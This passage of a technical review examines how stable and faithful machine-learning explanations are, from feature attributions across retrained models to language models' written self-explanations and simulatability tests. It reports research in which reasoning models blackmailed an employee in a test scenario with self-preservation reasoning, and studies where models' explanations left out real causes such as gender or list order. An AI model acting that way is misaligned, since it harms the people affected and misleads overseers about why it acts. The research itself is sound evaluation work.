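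In the complaint example, suppose "charged" and "bill" always appeared together in the training data. One model could learn to look for "charged" and another for "bill", and both would make the same errors on similar complaints.

Correlated features can change order of importance when a model is retrained, but correlation alone isn't enough to cause this. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public tabular datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. But a separate set of loan records had no unstable pairs, because one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important than the other.

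### Averaging over models

Giving up completeness offers a way out. Caraker and colleagues train M models and average each feature's importance:

φ̄ⱼ = (1/M) · Σ φⱼ(fᵢ).

If "charged" scores higher than "bill" in half the models and lower by the same amount in the other half, their average scores are equal and the two words tie. A random set of models will rarely split so evenly, so in practice the method counts two words as tied when the difference between their averages is not statistically significant.

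Averaging also settles the order of features that differ only slightly. Let Δ be the true average gap between two features and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. The chance that the average gives the wrong order is about Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this chance below 5% requires

M ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ².

A gap half as large as the standard deviation needs 11 models, while a gap of 0.15 standard deviations needs about 120.

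Caraker and colleagues tested this on two closely correlated measurements in the breast cancer data. The order of the two measurements flipped 45% of the time with single models, 30% with averages over 25 models and never with averages over 50. The last result is probably an artefact. There were only 50 models in total, so if no model could appear twice in an average, every average over 50 used the same models. The researchers' formula predicts a flip rate of about 14%.

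The averaged ranking describes what models trained this way tend to rely on, rather than what the deployed model relied on. In a simulation of loan applications, Caraker and colleagues found that 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants would receive a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave each applicant one stable reason, or a tie between types of income. But if the lender's model used only salary, telling an applicant that salary and bonus mattered equally would misreport how that decision was made.

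### From columns in a table to words in a sentence

The proof also applies to a single complaint. If two models score "charged" and "bill" in opposite orders, no complete ranking can match both. The argument that opposite orders must occur is harder to apply to text. Unlike a column such as income, which has a value in every record, a word appears in only some texts, and its effect depends on the words around it. Two words are rarely interchangeable, since "bill" can also be a person's name. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also start with the same differences between the two words, and the argument does not cover training methods with built-in preferences.

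Explanations of individual cases can be more stable than rankings for a whole dataset, although Caraker and colleagues argue that they are, on average, at least as unstable. Suppose every model gives "charged" a score of 0.6 and "bill" 0.1 in half of all complaints, and the reverse in the other half, with tiny variations between models. The order within each complaint stays the same across models, but the two words have almost the same average over the whole dataset. The variations therefore determine which word ranks first overall, and that order could flip half the time. A company that gives customers explanations of individual decisions should test those explanations directly.

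Caraker and colleagues ran a small experiment with ten copies of the language model DistilBERT. They added random noise to the attention weights of each copy and ran ten sentences through them. They scored each word by how much attention it received and compared the scores of neighbouring words, such as "not" and "bad". For 88% of the 59 pairs, the ranking of the two words flipped in more than 10% of the copies. When they instead trained the model on film reviews with five different random seeds, only 14.5% of pairs exceeded the same threshold. Training for three times as long gave the same figure.

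These percentages are shares of word pairs, not flip rates. With five models, a pair can pass the 10% threshold if just one model differs from the others. The two tests can't have used the same set of pairs, because no whole number of pairs out of 59 gives 14.5%.

The 14.5% figure is more relevant to ordinary retraining. Across the five trained models, the rankings of all the words in a sentence had an average correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for the noisy copies. Caraker and colleagues say the noisy copies represent the full range of good models, but they don't report checking that the copies still performed well. They also used attention weights instead of SHAP values, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't extend the theorem to language models.

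### Error or fact

When two equally accurate models have different explanations, both explanations may be right. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should reveal such differences, because the differences help people choose between models. For example, one model might use a protected characteristic, such as race, while another makes similar predictions without it. On this view, a high MCWME is not a goal in itself, because an explainer that gives the same word scores to models that work differently doesn't show how they differ.

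There is some evidence that differences in attributions reflect real differences between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared attributions for accurate models on 24 datasets. Attributions for three programs that build decision trees in similar ways had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 with one another, while those for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.43 with those for the tree models. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found that decision-making programs that behaved identically but had different attributions behaved differently when conditions changed.

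If LRP gives "charged" the top score in one model and "bill" in another, the complaints company can check whether the models really differ by deleting each word from the complaint and running both models. It can also try messages that contain only one of the words, such as "thanks for explaining my bill". If the models respond differently in the way the scores would predict, the disagreement reflects a real difference between them. If they respond alike to every such test, at least one explanation is probably misleading. This can happen, since LRP's scores for Loncour and colleagues' sentences without "John" varied between models that all classified every test sentence correctly.

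A correct explanation can still reveal an arbitrary decision process. If the lender's choice of seed determines whether an applicant's main reason is salary or bonus, a better explainer won't change that. The lender could base its decisions on the average output of all 25 models. Shapley values for an average of models equal the average of the models' Shapley values if the scores keep their plus and minus signs, so the averaged explanation would describe the system that made the decision.

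## Written explanations when the same question is asked again

In a self-explanation, the same model writes both the label and the reasons, so there is no separate explainer to rerun. Suppose the complaints company sends "I was charged twice on my bill and want a refund" to its model twice. The model might write "The customer reports a duplicate charge" the first time and "The customer wants money back" the second. The complaint and the model are unchanged, so the difference must come from how the model generates text.

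### Why the text varies

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "reports" has a probability of 0.6 and "wants" 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of zero always picks "reports". Each token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different draw near the start can change all the text after it.

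Temperature zero should produce the same text every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were always the same. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

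The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. Other users' requests can therefore alter the last digits of the probabilities, which can change the token chosen when two are almost equally likely. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this variation can occur without a random-number generator. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites evidence that it affects final answers as well as wording.

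When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slowed a test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. It makes an explanation repeatable but not necessarily stable, because the two tokens are still almost tied and an extra space in the complaint could change which one the model picks, just as rounding did. An auditor learns more by sampling many runs at the temperature the company uses.

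### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the first run returns "Billing. The customer reports a duplicate charge." A second run can differ in its label, its reasons or both.

| Label | Reasons | Example of a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "Billing. The customer was charged twice." |
| Same | Different | "Billing. The customer wants a refund." |
| Different | Similar | "Technical. The system charged the customer twice." |
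| Different | Different | "Technical. A refund requires a change to the account." |

Suppose a model answers "billing" in two runs but gives the reason as "duplicate charge" in one and "wants a refund" in the other. If it writes the label before the reason, both runs compute the same probabilities for the label, apart from rounding, so at least one of the reasons must be incomplete or wrong. If it writes a chain of thought before the label, the two runs may have reached "billing" through different reasoning, and both explanations could be faithful.

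If the model gives the same reason for both labels, that reason doesn't explain why it chose one over the other. The model may have given "billing" a probability of 0.6 and "technical" 0.4, with random sampling deciding between them. A complete explanation would have to mention how close the decision was.

When the label and the reasons both change, the explanation is at least consistent with the new answer. However, a model that generated a post hoc justification for whichever label it sampled would produce the same pattern.

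### Thirty runs per case

Counting these outcomes requires running each input many times. In *Assessing the Stability of LLM-Generated Explanations in Network Security via Repeated Sampling*, Turner, Gulum and Kantardžić (2026) ran four open-source models 30 times on each of 360 records of network traffic, producing 43,200 decisions with explanations. Security analysts rely on such explanations when they decide whether to act on a model's output.

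The study measured decisions and explanations separately. One measure of the decisions was entropy, which is 0 when all 30 runs agree. With two possible labels, it is 1 when the runs split evenly and 0.92 when they split 20 to 10. For the explanations, the researchers turned each text into an embedding, averaged the embeddings to find a centre, and looked for runs whose embeddings were far from it.

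Models that were accurate in a single run could still differ in how consistent their decisions and explanations were. The instability often appeared as isolated outliers on particular records rather than a general drift. An average can easily hide such outliers. If 29 explanations have a similarity of 0.95 to the centre and one has 0.30, the average is still 0.93.

A few reruns would probably miss such an outlier too. If a strange explanation appears once in 30 runs on average, five runs have only a 16% chance of including one, and 30 runs have a 64% chance. A 95% chance takes about 90 runs.

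Embeddings mostly capture topic, so an explanation that reverses the usual reason could still lie close to the centre. A sound explanation could lie far from it because that run chose a different label, but calculating a separate centre for each label would fix this.

The normal amount of variation also depends on the question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered each of 44 questions about one research paper eight times. The average cosine similarity between runs was 0.66 overall, but 0.75 for questions that asked only what data and sources the paper had used. A baseline measured on factual questions would therefore be too strict for a question such as "Why did you choose billing?"

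Explanations can also be similar in style but give different reasons. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues, 2026) treated each generated response as if it came from a separate human participant. The models' explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style. A shared template, such as "The customer states that…", would raise many similarity scores even if the reason after it changed.

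### Three prompts for the same records

A company may also reword its instructions to the model. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* They had a model decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. The model also had to score how much each field, such as the product name or price, contributed to its decision. One prompt asked for the answer and scores directly, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten worked examples with explanations.

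The researchers compared the rankings of the fields using Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. ChatGPT-5 had the best agreement, averaging about 0.6, which means that switching between two prompts reversed the order of roughly one in five pairs of fields. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) often scored between 0 and 0.5, so a quarter to a half of the pairs were reversed.

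Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because step-by-step reasoning can change how the model reaches its answer and the worked examples may lead it to imitate their scores. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, both of these prompts produced more faithful field rankings than the direct prompt, judging by how far accuracy fell when the researchers removed the top-ranked fields. For Claude, the choice of prompt made little difference to faithfulness, although its rankings agreed poorly across prompts. Average faithfulness can evidently stay much the same while the explanations of individual decisions change.

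Teofili and colleagues set the temperature to zero, repeated every experiment five times and reported less than 5% variation between runs. But that figure describes the study's overall metrics, in which differences between individual explanations can cancel out. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts, they would need to compute Kendall's tau between two runs of the *same* prompt.

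They also asked for scores for individual words, averaged them within each field and compared these averages with the model's direct scores for the fields. The correlations were often close to zero. This may be partly because averaging penalises long fields. For example, a five-word product name with one word scored 0.8 and four scored 0.05 has an average of 0.2, so it ranks below a one-word price scored 0.3, but it would rank first if the scores were added.

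Another comparison avoids this problem. The researchers asked each model to edit the records so that its own answer would flip, then checked whether it had changed the fields it had scored highest. Only 32 to 37% of the fields ChatGPT-5 edited were among those it had scored highest.

Teofili and colleagues' method, Ellmer, uses the agreement between prompts to choose what to test. It collects the fields or words that most often rank highest across the three prompts, then changes only those and reruns the model. Its explanations were about as good as those from full testing, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

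### Noisy shopping histories

In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and changed the data. They gave four models a shopper's history and a recommended product, and asked why the product suited the shopper. To change the history, they added random clicks, shuffled the order of events, added items from categories the shopper rarely used, replaced some items to imitate changing tastes, or deleted details such as ratings. With 20 invented shoppers, five kinds of change and five levels of severity, each model produced 500 pairs of explanations.

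The score combines similarity in word counts, keywords, phrasing and length. It averaged 0.532 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, 0.519 for Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion, and 0.492 for both smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion. The largest model scored 8% higher than the smallest, a difference of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The study did not rerun the models on an unchanged history as a baseline, and its results suggest that this matters. The average score was 0.533 at the mildest noise level and 0.524 at the most severe, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as graceful degradation. But if five times as much noise hardly lowers the score, the noise may not be why it is near 0.53. Two explanations of the same history might also score about 0.53, because the model words them differently. The largest model's advantage could then mean only that its wording varies less.

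Some of the changes should also have altered the explanation. At the highest severity, the imitation of changing tastes replaced up to half the shopper's history, yet it had the highest average score of the five, 0.512. In another case, with random books and household goods in the history, the explanation changed from "your consistent interest in mobile devices" to browsing "across electronics and various product categories". The new wording accurately describes the new history, but the difference counts as instability in the score.

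The models were also explaining a recommendation they hadn't made. The experiment therefore tests whether they describe a shopper consistently, but it provides little evidence about whether a model's explanation of its own decision is stable.

### A tool that changes only the wording

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether a model's reports about itself change when only the surrounding language changes. The reports described the model's state rather than its reasons for an answer, but they raise the same problem of how to check a model's account of itself.

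Four models had to submit data that would pass validation, but the system rejected every submission with a new requirement. With each action, the model had to describe its "current processing state" in words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool that supposedly cleared its internal caches and returned it to a neutral state, but the tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

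After the models used the relief tool, their next rating was 1.17 points lower on average (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39). In a control experiment, the models instead had a neutrally described tool for checking the system's status. Two further versions separated the relief tool's description from the message it returned. Each model ran ten times on each version at temperature zero.

| Model | Relief tool | Relief description only | Relief message only | Neutral tool |
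|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

Ratings fell 0.87 points more after the relief tool than after the neutral tool, which is a fairer estimate of the relief tool's effect than 1.17. This difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5.1 and was borderline for Grok. Szeider concludes that all four models failed the test, but the comparison with the neutral tool clearly supports this only for Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.1's ratings averaged about 2 before it used the tool, so they had little room to fall.

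A drop in ratings after the relief tool was used could also reflect when the models chose to use it. The tool's description recommended it for moments of "elevated processing strain", and unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones anyway. The neutral tool's description had no such advice, so the control doesn't fully rule out this explanation. Triggering both tools at random moments would rule it out.

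The relief description alone lowered ratings by 1.29 points on average, about as much as the full relief tool. Szeider concludes that the description is the main cause. However, neither partial version isolates one text completely, because the version with only the relief message still described the tool as a way to "get a fresh start", and the version with only the relief description still returned a message that the state had been reset. For Gemini, the two versions had almost the same effect.

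The models' written descriptions changed less than their numerical ratings. Positive labels such as "calm" rose from 34.5% to 39.4% after the relief tool, and negative ones such as "frustrated" fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, which could easily be chance. The evidence against the ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence against the written descriptions.

Szeider concedes that the reports might be faithful. The description could have changed something inside the model, which then reported the change correctly, much as a patient can truly feel less pain after taking a sugar pill. The experiment can't show whether this happened or the model simply wrote whatever fit the story. In either case, Szeider argues, the ratings are poor evidence of progress on the task.

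That conclusion is sound, but the original prompt asked about the model's processing state, not its progress. In a fairer test, Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Every submission failed, so using the tool gave no reason for a lower rating. Grok's ratings still fell by 1.12 points and Gemini's by 2.41 (1.71 as a simple average over all uses). Claude never used the tool under this instruction, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell. For Grok and Gemini, this is the best evidence in the study that the ratings didn't measure what the prompt asked for, although this version had no neutral tool for comparison.

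### Whether nondeterminism undermines faithfulness tests

Many faithfulness tests remove a word that the explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, and that language models violate this assumption. If one model can give different answers and reasons for the same input, it may reach the same answer through different reasoning, or its answer may change for reasons unrelated to the edit. They conclude that a single run isn't enough to determine whether an explanation is faithful.

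This is a good objection to tests that use one run before an edit and one after, because they don't measure how much outputs vary without an edit. A test can instead compare the whole range of outputs before and after the edit, without assuming that every run follows the same process.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, provide such a test:

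1. Sample k outputs for the original prompt and k for the changed one.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair of outputs for the original prompt, which gives the baseline variation.
3. Measure the similarity of every pair that has one output from each prompt.
4. Calculate how far these two sets of similarities differ.
5. Pool the 2k outputs, divide them at random into two new groups, and repeat the calculation many times.

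If the change had no effect, the original division should look like any of the random ones. The p-value is roughly the share of random divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the original one. Three runs of each prompt are barely enough, because there are only 20 ways to divide six outputs into two groups of three, so the p-value can't go much below 0.05.

The test can miss real changes. Suppose half the explanations of the original complaint cite the duplicate charge and half cite the refund, but after a typo is added they all cite the duplicate charge. Two explanations of the original agree about half the time, and so do an explanation of the original and one of the misspelt version. Since the two sets of similarities look alike, the test would probably find nothing. The excess measure described earlier detects the change because it also compares explanations of the misspelt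 version with each other. If disagreement counts as a distance of 1, the excess is 0.5 − ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25.

A difference between distributions shows that an edit had an effect, but not whether the explanations reported it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure how much changing each concept in a question shifts the distribution of answers, and how often the explanations cite that concept as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across concepts.

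In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job 100 times. It preferred the woman in 74% of runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the same candidate, now a man, in 30% of runs. None of the explanations mentioned gender. As a group, they therefore left out a major cause of the answers, though no single run could have shown this.

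A result for a group of explanations doesn't identify which ones were wrong, and a rejected applicant or a customer receives only one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) offer a way to test one reason in a single chain of thought. They keep the text before a chosen sentence and have the model write the rest again 100 times. They then compare the outcomes when the new text lacks that sentence's idea with the outcomes when the sentence is present. Because a model often returns to an idea later, a stricter version of the test counts only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

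They applied this to four reasoning models in a scenario where the models sometimes blackmailed an employee. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one stating that the model's survival came before ethics, had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Someone who read only one chain of thought could easily have mistaken self-preservation for the motive.

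Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences inserted into a chain of thought usually changed the decision much less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point. Faithfulness tests that edit the reasoning by hand may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters. Even with resampling, a small effect shows only that *writing* the sentence mattered little. The prospect of being shut down could still have influenced the model without the model mentioning it.

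## Written explanations across related questions

Suppose a user asks a language model whether sparrows can fly, and it says yes, explaining that all birds can fly. The user then asks whether penguins can fly, and the model says no. Both answers are correct, but the second contradicts the explanation for the first, so anyone who relied on that explanation would have expected the model to say yes about penguins. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* to illustrate consistency, which requires an explanation to hold for the other cases it covers. They measure consistency as the share of related questions that the model answers as a reader would expect from the explanation.

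Rerunning the same question can't reveal this fault, because the model might say "all birds can fly" every time it is asked about sparrows. The complaints company can test for it by sending the model related messages. If the model chose "billing" for one complaint "because the customer mentions a charge", it should also choose "billing" for "Thank you for removing the charge".

### Searching for contradictions

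One way to find inconsistent explanations is to search for pairs that contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, automated this search. Their model read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decided whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or left it open. It wrote an explanation first, and a separate network then chose the label from the explanation alone. The search kept the premise fixed:

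1. Turn the model's explanation into statements that contradict it, for example by removing "not".
2. Give each statement to a second model, trained to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
3. Run the original model on the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside."

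The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test examples. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the pairs by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the 540 pairs are realistic, or 4.51 for every 100 test examples. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed contradictions worded differently from those it looked for. Three manual searches found no contradictions.

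In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023), Jang, Majumder and colleagues made the search for contradictions faster. They added or removed negations, replaced adjectives and adverbs with their opposites, and replaced the last noun with an unrelated one. They ran both searches on WT5, a model with 220 million parameters. The older search took ten days and found contradictions for 2.19% of the test examples, while theirs took 40 minutes and found them for 12.88%. In one case, the model wrote "A dirt bike is a motorbike" for the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", and "A dirt bike is not a motorbike" for "The man is riding a motorbike". A better search might find more contradictions, as with attacks on word scores.

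Jang and colleagues also had people rate how well the explanations justified the answers. On commonsense questions, WT5 was rated higher than a model called CAGE, but the search found contradictions for more than twice as many examples with WT5 (0.95% against 0.42%). On the premise-and-hypothesis task, the better-rated of two models had far fewer contradictions. Two models per task are too few to show how ratings and contradictions are related, but the comparison with CAGE shows that good ratings don't guarantee consistency. Adding relevant facts from a knowledge base to the input reduced contradictions for every model, though the fall for WT5 on the premise-and-hypothesis task, from 12.88% to 11.45%, was not statistically significant.

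Two contradictory explanations can both be faithful, as Camburu and colleagues point out. Suppose a model is given a photo of a dog. Asked whether the photo shows an animal, it answers "yes" because there is a dog. Asked whether it shows a husky, it answers "no" because there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in the model's decision-making.

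The snowboarding model shows how this can happen. Its label depended only on the explanation, so the false statement that snowboarding is not done outside did cause the label "contradiction". Contradictory explanations therefore show that something is wrong with either the explanations or the decisions, but not which. If the model samples its text, the explanations may also contradict each other by chance when each question is run only once.

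An explanation can also fail to support the answer it accompanies. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested this on models that judged whether texts were toxic and gave reasons. They developed six measures of how well the reasons fit together and support the judgment, and applied them to four models with up to 70 billion parameters on five collections of texts. The models gave plausible explanations in response to simple prompts, but when asked how individual reasons related to the full set of reasons and to the judgment, they often gave inconsistent or irrelevant responses. The reasons may never have supported the judgment, or the models may only be bad at answering abstract questions about arguments.

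### Predicting the model's next answer

Most flawed explanations never produce an outright contradiction. A broader test measures simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, who may be a person or another model, sees the question and answer but not the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question.
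3. The observer sees the explanation and predicts again.
4. The researchers run the model on the related question and check both predictions.

The gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

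If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A negative value means the explanation misled the observer.

The observer has to predict what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. An observer who trusts the earlier explanation, "The customer reports a duplicate charge", will predict "other" for the message "Thanks for explaining my bill", but the crude billing rule sends that message to billing too. Without the explanation, the observer might have repeated the first label and been right.

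Chen and colleagues' measure of consistency doesn't include predictions made without the explanation, so a high score could partly reflect answers that are easy to predict anyway.

### Decisions based on short records

Mayne and colleagues applied this test to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models read short descriptions and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. For most tasks, the related question used another real record that differed from the first in at most two details. Five models, including at least three of the 18, acted as observers on 7,000 pairs of questions.

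Self-explanations helped the observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for normalised gains of 11 to 37%. With the best explanations, the observers made about a third fewer errors.

The score can't reach 100% if a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate the highest score a perfect observer could get. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%. Random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

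The researchers also replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The replacements were less useful for every family tested.

| Family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

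Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack. The differences are statistically clear, but other models' explanations provided 88 to 95% of the gain. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning how a capable model might reason about such a case, and little from anything specific to the model that made the decision.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could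 be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes records.

### People and models as observers

Using models as observers makes large experiments affordable, but explanations may help people less than they help models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds of observer. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and made related questions in seven ways, for instance by replacing a key term or adding a fact.

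When 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Judging explanations by how confident readers feel would therefore greatly overestimate their value.

The participants' comments show that explanations helped when they contained a rule that applied directly to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. One explanation misled a participant by comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

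Model observers appeared to benefit far more. Across explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. But these observers could decline to predict. Before seeing the explanations, the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions. That is worse than guessing, so the score probably counts refusals as errors, and some of the gain may come from observers answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model observer agreed with them only about 60% of the time, so gains measured with model observers are weak evidence that explanations help people.

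The type of related question also affected the results. People gained 6 percentage points on questions with an added fact but lost 2 on questions written by GPT-3.5. Hong and Roth conclude that researchers should treat the choice of related questions as part of the test.

### Word scores and written reasons

Simulatability can also be used to compare word scores directly with written reasons. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini tried to predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. To put attributions into words, the researchers inserted the highest-scoring word or sentence into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions,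 across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top evidence, reworded by a model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Scores for single words hardly helped, but this test was poorly suited to them. A word score mainly predicts the effect of removing that word, whereas this test kept the passage the same and changed only the question. A test that deleted words from the passage might suit word scores better.

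Adding the top word to the top sentence reduced the gain for all three models, even though it removed no information. This suggests that the results depend on how the observer reads an explanation as well as on what it contains.

Even the large gains from chains of thought may not be specific to the model that produced the reasoning. When the observer used Llama's chain of thought to predict the *other* two models, the average gain was 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama itself. Reasoning about one question can reveal facts that help answer another question about the same passage, whichever model is answering.

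### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, reached a less favourable conclusion than Mayne and colleagues. They studied cases, mostly from real chatbot conversations, in which a model did something unexpected. An investigating model edited the prompt in several ways, and the researchers measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 responses to each version.

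In 26 of 30 responses, for example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range of possible values for code that generated random numbers from two parameters named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to misinterpret the code.

An observer then saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues compared the observer's accuracy with and without the model's self-explanation. They tested explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, using five observers of different strengths. The explanations did not improve accuracy for either model.

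They then trained both Qwen models to write explanations like those from the investigations, including the edits that supported each cause. These explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. They contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong, and strong observers could already predict well from the conversation alone. The training material may have contributed to the problem, since the researchers acknowledge that much of it was probably partly incorrect.

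Training worked better when the models only had to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same conversations. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict both themselves and each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the accuracy was not evidence of special self-knowledge. The small advantage Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations may not extend to this kind of task.

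Chains of thought can also omit the cause of a model's choice. An investigator asked a Qwen model to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the programme's popularity. But *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it only four times.

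Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A model that classifies a patient from a few listed details can usefully state which ones it considers important. But the cause of an unexpected mistake may be something the model wouldn't normally mention, such as a parameter name or the order of a list. Sorting complaints is closer to Mayne and colleagues' tasks, so the company's explanations may be useful on average. Staff are most likely to want an explanation when a complaint is sent somewhere unexpected, but that may be when the explanations are least useful.

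### Training for consistency

Chen and colleagues tried to train a model to give more consistent explanations. They had GPT-4 write questions related to an existing question and its explanation, and had Claude 2 answer them consistently with that explanation. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the results. Average consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used for training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

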